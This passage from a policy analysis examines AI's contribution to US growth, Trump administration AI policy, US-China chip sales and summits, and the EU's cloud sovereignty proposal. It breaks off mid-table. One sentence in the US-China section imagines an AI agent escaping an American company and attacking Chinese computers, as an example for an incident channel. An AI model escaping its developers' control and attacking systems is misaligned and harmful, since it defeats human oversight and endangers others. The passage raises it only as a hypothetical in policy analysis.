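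The plan also includes economic measures that would make sense even without a Chinese rival. It aims to bring high-paying jobs and raise living standards, and its 90 or so actions include speeding up infrastructure construction and setting up a programme to export American AI to partners. For workers, it proposes teaching AI skills, retraining people and creating a research hub to measure AI's effect on employment, as Hujber describes in an article for the non-profit SSTI. But a research hub is cheap, so proposing one is little evidence of how much the government would give up for workers.

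### How much growth comes from AI

AI's share of American growth is hard to measure because the national accounts have no line for it. Economists therefore add up broader categories that contain AI spending. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) uses four: software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and their accessories. A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. For example, a category that makes up 1% of GDP and grows at an annual rate of 20% adds about 0.2 percentage points.

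When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but so do imports, which the national accounts subtract. GDP doesn't change, because nobody in the United States produced the server. The subtraction only removes foreign production from a measure of domestic production, and doesn't mean that the import did any harm.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports Soto and colleagues' results for two quarters. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, made a similar calculation in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips for the third quarter of 2026. The table compares these estimates.

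| Period | Estimate | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | About as much as imports subtracted | About zero |

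The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, so AI accounted for about a third of that growth even after subtracting imports. Knightley also puts the share at a third for the year. The Econbrowser comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic work, so AI's full contribution in the third quarter was probably above zero.

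Estimates for 2025 differed even more. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of that year to information-processing equipment and software, according to Gizmodo. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the share at 39% for the third quarter, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth over the year. These estimates cover different periods and treat imports differently, so they contradict each other less than they appear to. Still, people who want to cite a large share can find one, such as the 65% over three quarters in the investment company Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, a figure from before the government revised its data.

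Even the careful estimates contain guesses, because the category of computers includes ordinary office machines and the category of power facilities includes lines to factories unrelated to AI. Soto and colleagues also cannot tell whether imported computers went to businesses or consumers, so they scale the import figure by the share of capital goods in trade. They found little sign so far that AI has raised productivity across the economy. The growth Americans have seen comes mostly from building AI infrastructure, and much less from using AI.

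### What a limit would cost a president

These contributions measure increases in spending. If an agreement had held AI investment and the related imports level in the first quarter of 2026, growth would have been about 1.4% instead of 2.1%, according to the estimate that subtracts imports and leaving aside knock-on effects. An agreement that made companies cut their spending would have reduced growth further. In the last quarter of 2025, holding spending level would have lowered growth by about a seventh of a percentage point. A government that counted investment without subtracting imports would overestimate the loss in both quarters.

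Voters and investors, however, see construction sites and share prices rather than the import correction. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend about $892 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to forecasts collected by Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026) in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*. A year earlier, analysts had expected $465 billion. Not all of this money goes to AI, but Knightley finds that data centres and power generation are the only parts of American construction that are growing.

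Share prices spread the effect to people with no connection to the industry. Knightley notes that households' financial assets have risen from $109 trillion to $142 trillion since the release of ChatGPT. If people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, that adds about $144 billion a year to spending, or 0.44% of GDP. The calculation attributes the whole rise to AI, which is surely too much, and the 1.5 cents is an assumption. But a treaty that frightened investors could reduce consumer spending within months, and a president facing an election would not regard a fall in imports as making up for that.

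President Trump has used the growth figures politically. On 29 October 2026, the first estimate put third-quarter growth at 3.4%. On the way to a rally in South Carolina, Trump pointed to the number and said the country was doing "unbelievably well" (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). The government then raised the estimate to 4.3% (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

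If the government limited AI, growth in other parts of the economy would make up for some of the lost growth. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is taking construction workers and other resources away from the rest of the economy. Investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and housing construction is shrinking. A limit on AI would free some of those workers. But the people it hurt would know immediately, while those who would later buy the additional houses would not yet know they stood to benefit, so the political damage would be greater than the economic damage.

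How much a limit on AI would hurt the economy depends as much on the kind of limit as on the size of the boom. Safety tests before a model's release would not affect most data centre construction. A cap on the computing power used in training could make planned data centres worthless, and investors would react before it took effect.

### Overriding the states

American states have passed their own AI laws, and the federal government has tried to stop them. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress sought to ban enforcement of such laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

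A president can't repeal a state law, so the order works indirectly. It directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers onerous. States with laws on the list may lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order also calls for a federal law that would override conflicting state ones.

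The order's opening section makes both the economic and the strategic argument. It credits the administration with trillions of dollars of investment, then describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy". Its complaints are mostly domestic. It says that fifty sets of rules burden start-ups and that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models. Its example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of protected groups by automated systems. Repealing that law might save a company money on compliance, but would do little to help a leading laboratory train a stronger model than its Chinese rivals.

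The order's drafters may not propose overriding state laws on child safety, on state governments' own use of AI, or, apart from general permitting reforms, on data centre infrastructure. The data centre exemption suggests that winning the race does not come before everything else, because a state that blocks construction directly limits the country's computing power. The exemption also hurts growth. It could reflect respect for the states' traditional powers or fear of voters who don't want a data centre next door.

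In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Someone who cared about growth could like this bargain because it burdens four companies and relieves thousands, but someone who cared only about the lead over China would have more doubts, since those four companies are the ones competing with China.

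The draft met opposition within hours. House Democrats rejected it, unions and consumer groups attacked its suspension of state laws, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that by late October Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law and a court fight over Colorado was under way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. In terms of Putnam's two-level game, the White House could not win domestic support for its preferred policy, even with no foreign government involved.

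### Companies and voters

The AI industry has had direct access to the White House. Jensen Huang, until recently the head of the chip designer Nvidia, played a large part in shaping the White House's approach to China and AI, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Trump announced on 29 September 2026 that he and a group of AI company leaders had signed an accord on internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Such reviews do not affect construction plans.

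But the companies don't all want the same thing. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by September, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, and that Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving. Lobbying by the leading laboratories therefore can't explain why the president refused a slowdown. It could still help explain the campaign against state laws, since a company that favours one limit on all its competitors can still dislike having fifty different state limits.

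Many voters oppose this push for growth, especially when it involves data centres, which draw power from the same grids as households and so raise worries about electricity prices. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas and a strong supporter of Trump, reversed an earlier position during a tight re-election race and urged the state's environmental regulators to stop issuing new permits. He put investment in Texas at risk to win votes, which is better evidence of what voters wanted than any speech. *Trump's adamant AI stance* (Leubsdorf, 2026) treats the president's position as a burden for Republican candidates. Trump responded by alleging a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

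Construction creates jobs now, while automation threatens others. Knightley cites a count by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, in which employers named AI as the reason for 112,713 job cuts, 24% of the total. They named it more often than any other cause for five months in a row. Employers may blame AI because investors like to hear it, so the true number could be lower. Unemployment among graduates aged 20 to 24 was 9.7% in July 2026, against 2.7% for all graduates. If voters link those figures with AI, a government that cares about prosperity could start to favour limits on automation while still opposing limits on construction.

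### Guardrails without regulation

Trump's statements in November 2026 show the administration trying to allow some guardrails on AI while opposing strong regulation. Early in the month, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. According to Business Standard's version of the speech, he then said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

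Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports Trump as opposing "globalist" regulation rather than "robust" regulation. "Robust" would cover strong rules of any origin, including American ones, while "globalist" would cover international rules and leave room for strict domestic ones. The "globalist" version fits better with his remark about guardrails, but it is less favorable to a treaty. In either case, Trump also opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, so voluntary reviews look much more acceptable to him than a cap on training.

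### Is growth the real reason?

Garekar attributes Trump's refusal to slow down mainly to competition with China. Trump gave the same reason in September, when he said he did not want to give up the American edge, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The condition he attached to guardrails also concerned China, not jobs. On this reading, rivalry drives the policy, and officials use growth to justify it to the public.

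Decisions that involve a sacrifice are a better guide, but only where growth and the lead over China call for different choices.

| Decision | Effect on growth | Effect on the lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing much AI hardware from broad tariffs | Helps | Helps |
| Refusing a slowdown | Helps | Helps if China would not slow down too |
| Trying to override state consumer laws | Helps a little | Almost none |
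| Leaving data centre rules to the states | Hurts | Hurts |
| Requiring licences for chips in five more countries | Hurts | Helps |

The tariff exemption is a sacrifice for an administration that values tariffs. AI-related goods made up 23% of American imports in 2025, according to research cited by Axios, so the administration gave up considerable potential revenue and some protection for domestic manufacturers. But cheap hardware helps both growth and the lead over China, so the exemption isn't evidence that either aim matters more. The November 2026 licence rule is evidence for the lead, because it puts business at risk to keep Chinese companies from using advanced chips. It restricts the supply of those chips to customers through data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although the Commerce Department issued it under pressure after an espionage scandal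 involving Huang. The campaign against state consumer laws could reflect a desire for growth or the administration's dislike of rules it considers ideological. Sales of Nvidia chips to China would be stronger evidence for growth, since they bring in revenue even though they help the rival.

The US government is open about its rivalry with China, which also counts against the theory that growth is a cover story for it. Its plan is called "Winning the AI Race", and the first paragraph of one of its orders includes the word "supremacy". If there is any deception, the government could just as easily be using the Chinese threat to justify relieving companies of ordinary consumer protection rules.

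Washington's response to a serious Chinese offer to limit AI, with inspections, would be better evidence than any speech of whether rivalry or growth mattered more. The offer would have to preserve the American lead, because a government driven by rivalry would also refuse a deal that let China catch up. If Washington accepted despite the lost investment, rivalry would have been the main obstacle. If it trusted the inspections and still refused, growth would be the likelier reason, and better verification would not persuade it. A collapse in AI shares would be another test. A government that cared mainly about growth would then have less to lose from a limit, while one that cared mainly about China would have as much reason to resist as before.

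## Chip sales and summit talks between the United States and China

A country that sells advanced AI chips to a rival earns money but also gives the rival computing power, which makes it harder for the seller to stay ahead. The US government faced this conflict in 2025 and 2026 over two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, while the Chinese government had to decide whether its companies could buy them. Over the same period, the two countries' leaders held a series of summits where they discussed AI along with tariffs, soybeans and Iran.

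### What a contest for relative gains predicts

If both governments cared only about relative gains, we would expect the leading country to withhold its best chips and the follower to buy all it could. A chip sale widens the gap by giving the leader income, but narrows it by giving the follower computing power, which is usually what the follower lacks most. American export controls since 2022 fit this prediction, as do Chinese purchases of restricted chips through intermediaries.

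Under the same assumption, if the two governments agree about what a sale would do, they should never both approve it, because anything that improves the leader's relative position worsens the follower's by the same amount. If both do approve it, either they disagree about the effects of the chips or at least one of them wants something other than relative position.

### From the H20 to the H200

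Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market and made it weak enough to satisfy the export rules of the time. The Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Although China was behind the United States in AI, Beijing then in effect blocked the sales, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had shrunk to zero.

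The H200 was a harder test because it performs about six times as well as the H20. It also trains large models far more efficiently than Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, though it is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States still withholds from China. After meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. By December, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, for a total of around $54 billion. Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

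In early January 2026, Chinese officials asked some technology companies to halt their orders for Nvidia's H200 chips, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). That same week, Huang said that Chinese demand was "very high" and that the purchase orders implied Beijing's approval.

Later that month the US government formally approved the sales, with three main conditions. Officials would review each application individually. China could receive no more than half as many chips as Nvidia sold to American customers. The chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures, had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

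In the same week, Chinese customs authorities told their agents that H200s were not permitted to enter the country. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and discussed exemptions for universities and research.

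The ban turned out to be partial. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that in July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference, which means running a trained model.

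Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, with licences for up to 100,000 chips each, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. If all ten licences were for the maximum, the United States was prepared to allow about five times as many chips into China as Beijing was. ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

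Nvidia's accounts show a smaller trade. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about 90,000 chips at $27,000 each. At that price, the 600,000 chips that two unnamed people told Reuters were in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China only in August, so unless Reuters's sources were wrong, most of that stock had probably not yet been counted as sales.

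On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Beijing was still withholding import approvals, and the scandal around Huang had brought more scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China. Either could explain the halt. Because the company announced it, the halt is weak evidence of what either government wanted.

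The US government had also tightened its rules the day before Kress spoke, when the Commerce Department issued its licence rule for chips going to five more countries. The rule also requires a licence in some cases where a data centre abroad rents substantial computing power to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's Commerce Ministry objected that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents.

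### Washington's reasons for selling

The most direct American gain from H200 sales to China was government revenue. A 25% tariff would have raised about $13.5 billion on the $54 billion of orders, but it comes to around $600 million on the $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold in the autumn quarter. The sales also did little for American growth. They made up about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, and the company's total revenue doubled over the year with little contribution from China.

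Huang's most frequent argument was about market share. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that to "concede that market" would be a disservice to the country. Huang had a commercial interest in this argument, and he had lobbied the White House for months before it approved the sales. The approval may therefore reflect Nvidia's influence more than the government's concern about market share.

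The trade truce probably mattered more. In 2025 the two countries ended a trade war with an agreement that lowered tariffs and committed China to buying American farm goods. The United States depends on China for rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump allowed H200 sales to China after trade negotiations, and refusing could have put the truce at risk. The timing suggests that the United States allowed the sales partly in exchange for the truce, but it isn't proof, because Nvidia was lobbying for the same decision.

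Whatever its mix of motives, the administration was willing to give up some of the US lead in AI, within limits. Many American critics of China feared that the chips would strengthen its military and reduce that lead. A government that shared this fear and cared only about its lead would not have licensed hundreds of thousands of them. But the administration also withheld the Blackwell chips and set a cap, which a government interested only in money would not have done.

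### Beijing's reasons for refusing

Chinese companies wanted the chips badly, so the government's refusal drove buyers on the mainland to unofficial sellers. By the end of October, these sellers were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000), about three times its price a year earlier, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. Eight chips at the reported official price would cost $216,000. A server contains other parts, but they don't explain why the price tripled.

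Chinese companies were short of H200s largely because of a decision by their own government. American export controls can't explain all of the shortage, because Washington had already licensed the chips and a huge stock of them was waiting across the border in Hong Kong.

That makes the import limits some of the best evidence in any of the cases that a government will give up AI capability for digital sovereignty. Beijing's worry about dependence is understandable, because Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months. A Chinese company that built its data centres around American chips could not know whether it could replace them. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry expert, told Global Times that China should keep developing its own chips and computing capabilities.

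Protecting domestic chipmakers is a related and partly economic aim. Huawei and its Chinese competitors need customers to pay for research and programmers who know their systems. Nvidia's software makes its chips more useful and harder to give up. If companies run their finished models on Chinese processors, the chipmakers gain income and experience. Xiang argues that many of these tasks don't need high-end chips. Training the largest models still requires them, which explains why officials made an exception for it.

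Beijing may also have used the limits as a bargaining tool in its talks with Washington. Reuters raised this possibility in January, and officials did relax the ban shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. If this was a tactic, it had produced few visible results by November, when most of the chips were still in Hong Kong and the American rules were getting tighter.

An American negotiator who offered H200s in return for Chinese restraint in an AI agreement would be offering chips that Beijing had already turned away in bulk. Under the two-interest model, access to chips looks like an ideal inducement, because the follower is supposed to want computing power more than anything. Beijing might value a promise not to cut off supplies that China already uses more than an offer of new chips, if it believed the promise.

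### Were both sides playing a longer game?

Both governments may instead have cared about relative gains all along but looked further ahead. On this reading, Washington sold chips to keep China dependent. Chinese programmers would go on writing software for Nvidia's systems, Chinese chipmakers would lose customers, and the United States could still cut off supplies in a crisis. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, made this argument on CNBC in July 2025, when he said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. On the same reading, Beijing refused the chips to avoid that dependence, accepting a weaker position for a few years to be free of American pressure later.

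If both governments believe that large chip sales help the United States in the long run, Washington should offer the chips and Beijing should refuse them, which is roughly what happened. On this reading, the assumption behind the obvious prediction could still be right even though the prediction was wrong.

The details fit the long-run reading less well. The table compares that reading with a simpler one, in which Washington wanted revenue and a truce and Beijing wanted to protect its chipmakers.

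| Fact | Revenue, truce and protection | Long-run advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Washington allows the H200 but withholds Blackwell chips | Fits partly | Fits well |
| Washington collects a 25% tariff | Fits well | Fits badly |
| Approval follows trade talks | Fits well | Fits badly |
| Washington restricts rented computing abroad | Fits badly | Fits badly |
| Beijing turns away most of the licensed chips | Fits well | Fits well |
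| Beijing admits some chips for training | Fits well | Fits partly |

The 25% tariff is hard to reconcile with a long-run strategy of making Chinese buyers dependent on American chips, because a seller who wants to create dependence should keep prices low. If Chinese buyers paid any part of the tariff, it made Chinese alternatives more attractive. The United States would also have had reason to create dependence without a truce to protect, so the strategy doesn't explain why the decision came out of trade talks.

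The November rule requiring licences for rented computing makes most sense if Washington wants China to have less computing power, as the obvious prediction holds. A government that wanted Chinese companies to depend on the United States would encourage them to rent American chips in Malaysia, where the operator can lock them out overnight. A government that wanted revenue would also encourage this. American policy seems to have followed different aims at different times, depending on who had the president's attention.

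A small number of chips did reach the mainland with both governments' approval. Those sales are hard to explain by relative gains alone, because they cannot have improved both countries' positions relative to each other. The two governments may have judged the effects differently, with Beijing expecting the chips to help train Chinese models and Washington expecting China to depend on American chips. Or each may have wanted something unrelated to relative position, such as satisfied companies at home.

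China may plausibly be limiting chip imports to become independent in the long run, but the available facts also fit protectionism, because both aims call for the same limits. If Chinese chips caught up with Nvidia's, a government that wanted only independence could safely open its market, while one that wanted to protect an industry would keep it closed. Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, which suggests that they regard independence as the aim. But commentators in China seldom contradict official policy, so their agreement is weak evidence of the government's motive.

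### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI came up at each meeting, during much longer negotiations about trade and security.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Other matters |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14–15 May | The governments agree to hold a dialogue on AI | 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm goods, new boards for trade and investment, Iran |
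| Washington, 24 September | They set up the dialogue and agree on a channel for AI incidents | Lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way, coal, rare earths, the truce, Iran, shipping tolls |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | They talk of guardrails and of human involvement in military decisions | Tariff cuts, the truce, oil shipments, and talks with Russia on nuclear arms and Ukraine |

China's Foreign Ministry said the leaders had constructive exchanges on AI at the May meeting and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The commercial results were more specific. NewKerala's *White House Reveals Major US-China Trade and Iran Accords, Omits Taiwan* (2026) lists the aircraft and farm goods, and notes that the White House fact sheet omitted Taiwan although the leaders had discussed it at length.

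The United States and China sent mismatched delegations to an earlier AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans were technical experts and the Chinese were political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. This time the trade negotiators took over, and Quartz (2026) reported in July that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American delegation. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the change was practical because the trade teams already meet often and have a stable channel. As a result, the analysis says, the dialogue is likely to lean towards trade-related subjects such as export controls.

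The choice of negotiators affects what an agreement might contain. Trade officials, unlike safety experts, can offer tariff relief and purchases in exchange for a limit on AI. But they may not know which limits would reduce the danger, and they answer to farmers and exporters who don't want a soybean deal to fail over model testing.

The September summit produced the most written commitments. The White House said in a fact sheet that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would hold the next exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The name reflects Trump's view that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Both governments also confirmed that they had agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and said they would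 speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

An incident channel can prevent a misunderstanding. If an AI agent that escaped from an American company attacked Chinese computers, for example, a quick call could stop Beijing from treating the attack as a deliberate act of war. The channel doesn't limit models or data centres or give foreign inspectors access, so it conflicts with neither growth nor sovereignty. For the same reason, an agreement to set one up is little evidence that either government would accept restraint. Using the channel will be harder than agreeing to it, because a government that reports an accident has to admit that it lost control of a system. Leaders who worry about how they look at home may find that especially unwelcome.

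Most of the other business in Washington concerned trade. China planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, and the two sides recommended better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. Bessent announced that they would extend the trade truce by only two months. He said China was meeting its target for soybeans but lagging on other farm goods, while American officials complained about deliveries of rare earths, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Trump also asked Xi to have China produce more refined oil. High energy prices could hurt Republicans in the coming midterm elections, which gave the White House a domestic reason to keep relations calm.

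On 9 November China extended its side of the truce into January 2027, but a week later, three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington issued its new chip rule. The summit went ahead and the truce survived, so Beijing evidently valued the truce enough to put up with the rule. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reported that the talks brought no changes in tariffs. They also brought no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology. The $60 billion in tariff reductions mentioned in some reports is probably the September proposal, counting both countries' reductions.

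### "Human control" and "guardrails"

The two governments use different words to describe what they have agreed on AI. At the White House in September, Xi called for keeping AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after the November meeting, China again described the two countries as keeping AI "always under human control". Trump instead spoke of "joint guardrails" and gave no details.

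China's phrase covers AI in general and matches the principle against loss of control in the country's non-binding safety framework. The phrase doesn't specify who should have control or what they should be able to do, such as switch off a system or approve its actions in advance. Trump's term "guardrails" is even vaguer, since it could mean anything from a treaty to a company's own review. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation on safety on the same day that Trump spoke in Shenzhen against regulation.

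Bessent gave the most specific account, which concerns only military uses. After returning from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that both leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved" in any military decision a superintelligent system makes. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as then saying that such a system should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

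Requiring human involvement in every military decision is different from requiring it only for major actions. The first rule would cover supply planning and the defence of ships against missiles, where people may be too slow to take part. The second would leave these tasks to machines and would need a definition of "major". "Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved, but the system has in effect made the decision.

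No written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained by late November how human control would work in practice. Xi and President Joe Biden had set a firmer precedent on a narrower subject in November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that affirmation.

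Bessent stressed that the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, which is probably why they could reach it. Commanders want their weapons to obey them, and rulers who worry about regime security have even more reason to keep armed force under human control. Each government would want such a rule for its own army whatever the other did, at least as long as human approval didn't slow the army down in battle. In wartime it might, and neither side can check whether the other's systems still wait for human approval.

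The speeches are weak evidence that Beijing is readier than Washington to limit AI, even though Xi asks for cooperation on safety and Trump speaks against regulation. As the follower in AI, China has reason to favour limits that would bind the United States first, and it can call for them without giving anything up. China has stopped its companies from importing chips in order to become more self-reliant, but nothing in the three summits required either country to stop training a model for the sake of safety.

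The truce expires in January 2027. If trade relations break down but the two governments keep the incident channel open, that will be better evidence that they value the channel for safety than anything either president said in Shenzhen.

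## Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act and its delayed AI Act

China turned away American chips partly to avoid depending on a rival. European governments have a similar worry about depending on the United States, an ally, because American companies supply most of the cloud services that European ministries, hospitals and businesses use. These services rent out computers, storage or software over a network, and many large AI models run on them. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, which drafts the laws of the European Union (EU), proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to reduce this dependence. Later that month the EU gave companies more time to comply with parts of its AI Act, the safety law it had passed in 2024. The cloud proposal is mainly about digital sovereignty and the delay is mainly about growth, and these aims sometimes conflict.

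### What European governments fear

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad, as Chatham House, a British research institute, explains in a study of national AI strategies. The authorities need a warrant or another legal order, but that order comes from the American legal system, and a European government may never hear of it. In June 2025 French senators asked a Microsoft executive under oath whether the company could guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent. The executive said no, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

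Governments also fear losing a service in a dispute. In February 2025 Washington imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who, according to press reports, then lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. On 12 June 2026, nine days after the Commission presented its proposal, a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* argues that the suspension did more for the sovereignty campaign than any official announcement could have. Customers can often switch models within days, but moving a ministry's files to a new cloud can take months. No European government lost its cloud services in either case, so the worst version of this fear remains hypothetical.

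The United States has also put more pressure on the EU to weaken its rules for technology companies, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). In February 2025 the White House threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules it considered unfair to American companies. Such threats are more effective against a government that relies on the services of the companies it regulates, because it has more to lose from a dispute.

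European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70%. Ströbele Romero's *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (2026) cites a study for the European Parliament that puts the European share at 13%. European providers' sales may still have grown, since they would have earned slightly more in 2022 than in 2017 if the market had doubled. The shares also combine trivial and critical uses, so they don't show how many ministries would stop working if an American company withdrew.

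### A law with two aims

The idea for the law came from a 2024 report on European competitiveness, in which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, recommended a cloud and AI act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, he argued that Europe needs computing power and AI to modernize its economy, which would raise growth and eventually living standards. Draghi also advised the EU to keep a foothold in areas where it needs sovereignty, such as security and encryption. The Commission gave sovereignty more prominence. It presented the law as part of a Technological Sovereignty Package, which also covers semiconductors and open-source software, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, an official summary of the proposal.

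The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) identifies two problems. The EU has too little computing capacity, most of it in a few places, and it depends on foreign companies for cloud and AI services. The Commission compared three options for each. To increase capacity, it chose the middle option, in which the EU sets rules and provides money but national governments do the work. To reduce dependence, it chose the strictest option, with obligations for public buyers instead of a voluntary scheme.

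Article 1 of the proposal sets out two separate objectives. One is the competitiveness and innovation of Europe's cloud and AI industry, and the other is resilience and "strategic autonomy". Neither includes overtaking another power or preventing an AI catastrophe, the two interests represented in the models of an AI race.

### Four levels of sovereignty

The proposal would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists what a supplier must show for each level. A service at a higher level must also meet the requirements of the levels below it.

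| Level | Foreign ownership | Data and staff | Software | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Data and equipment stay in the EU unless the customer asks otherwise | State-of-the-art security | The supplier itself, then a national authority |
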